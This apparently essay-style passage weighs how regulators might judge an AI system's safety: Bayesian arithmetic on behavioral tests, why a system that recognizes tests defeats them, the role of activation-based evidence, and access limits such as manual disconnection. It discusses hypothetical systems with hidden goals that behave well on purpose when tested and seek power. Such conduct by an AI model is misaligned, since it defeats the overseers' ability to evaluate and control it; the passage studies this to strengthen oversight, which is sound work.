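A high behavioral score can justify more supervision, but a low score doesn't necessarily justify less, because the two possible mistakes can differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that approving a dangerous system would do 1,000 times as much harm as restricting a safe one. An official who wants to minimize expected harm should then restrict any system with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

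Suppose the official starts with a 5% chance that a new system is a planner with a hidden, dangerous objective. A behavioral test catches 90% of such systems and never raises a false alarm. If the system passes, the chance falls to about 0.5%, which is still five times the acceptable level. Passing a second, equally good test, whose failures are independent of the first's, would lower it to about 0.05%.

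A further behavioral test is unlikely to be independent in this way, because a system that recognized one test would often recognize the other. Examining the system's activations would have different weaknesses. For example, it might miss a plan because the investigator looked in the wrong layer, which has little to do with whether the system was behaving well on purpose. This is the strongest argument for requiring internal evidence. Even a mediocre internal test may add more to a good behavioral record than many more hours of behavioral testing would.

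But these figures are invented, and nobody has shown that examining large language models' activations can catch 90% of hidden planners, or even half. Even in short poems by Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers couldn't rule out plans that their method had missed. A rule that required proof that a system doesn't plan would therefore keep nearly every advanced system from being called safe, including many that are safe. A more realistic rule could require positive evidence about particular dangers, such as whether the activations that represent being in a test affect the model's behavior.

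Developers can also support a narrower claim, that the system won't seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it will actually receive. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the claim that it wouldn't do so on any physically possible input. The narrower claim can rest partly on limits on what reaches the system and what it can do. For instance, the operators of the grid controller could keep it off outside networks and make sure they can disconnect it by hand. They would have reason to take both precautions even if they never found out whether it plans. But they would have to keep the precautions in place, and the evidence for the system's safety would no longer apply if they gave it wider access.
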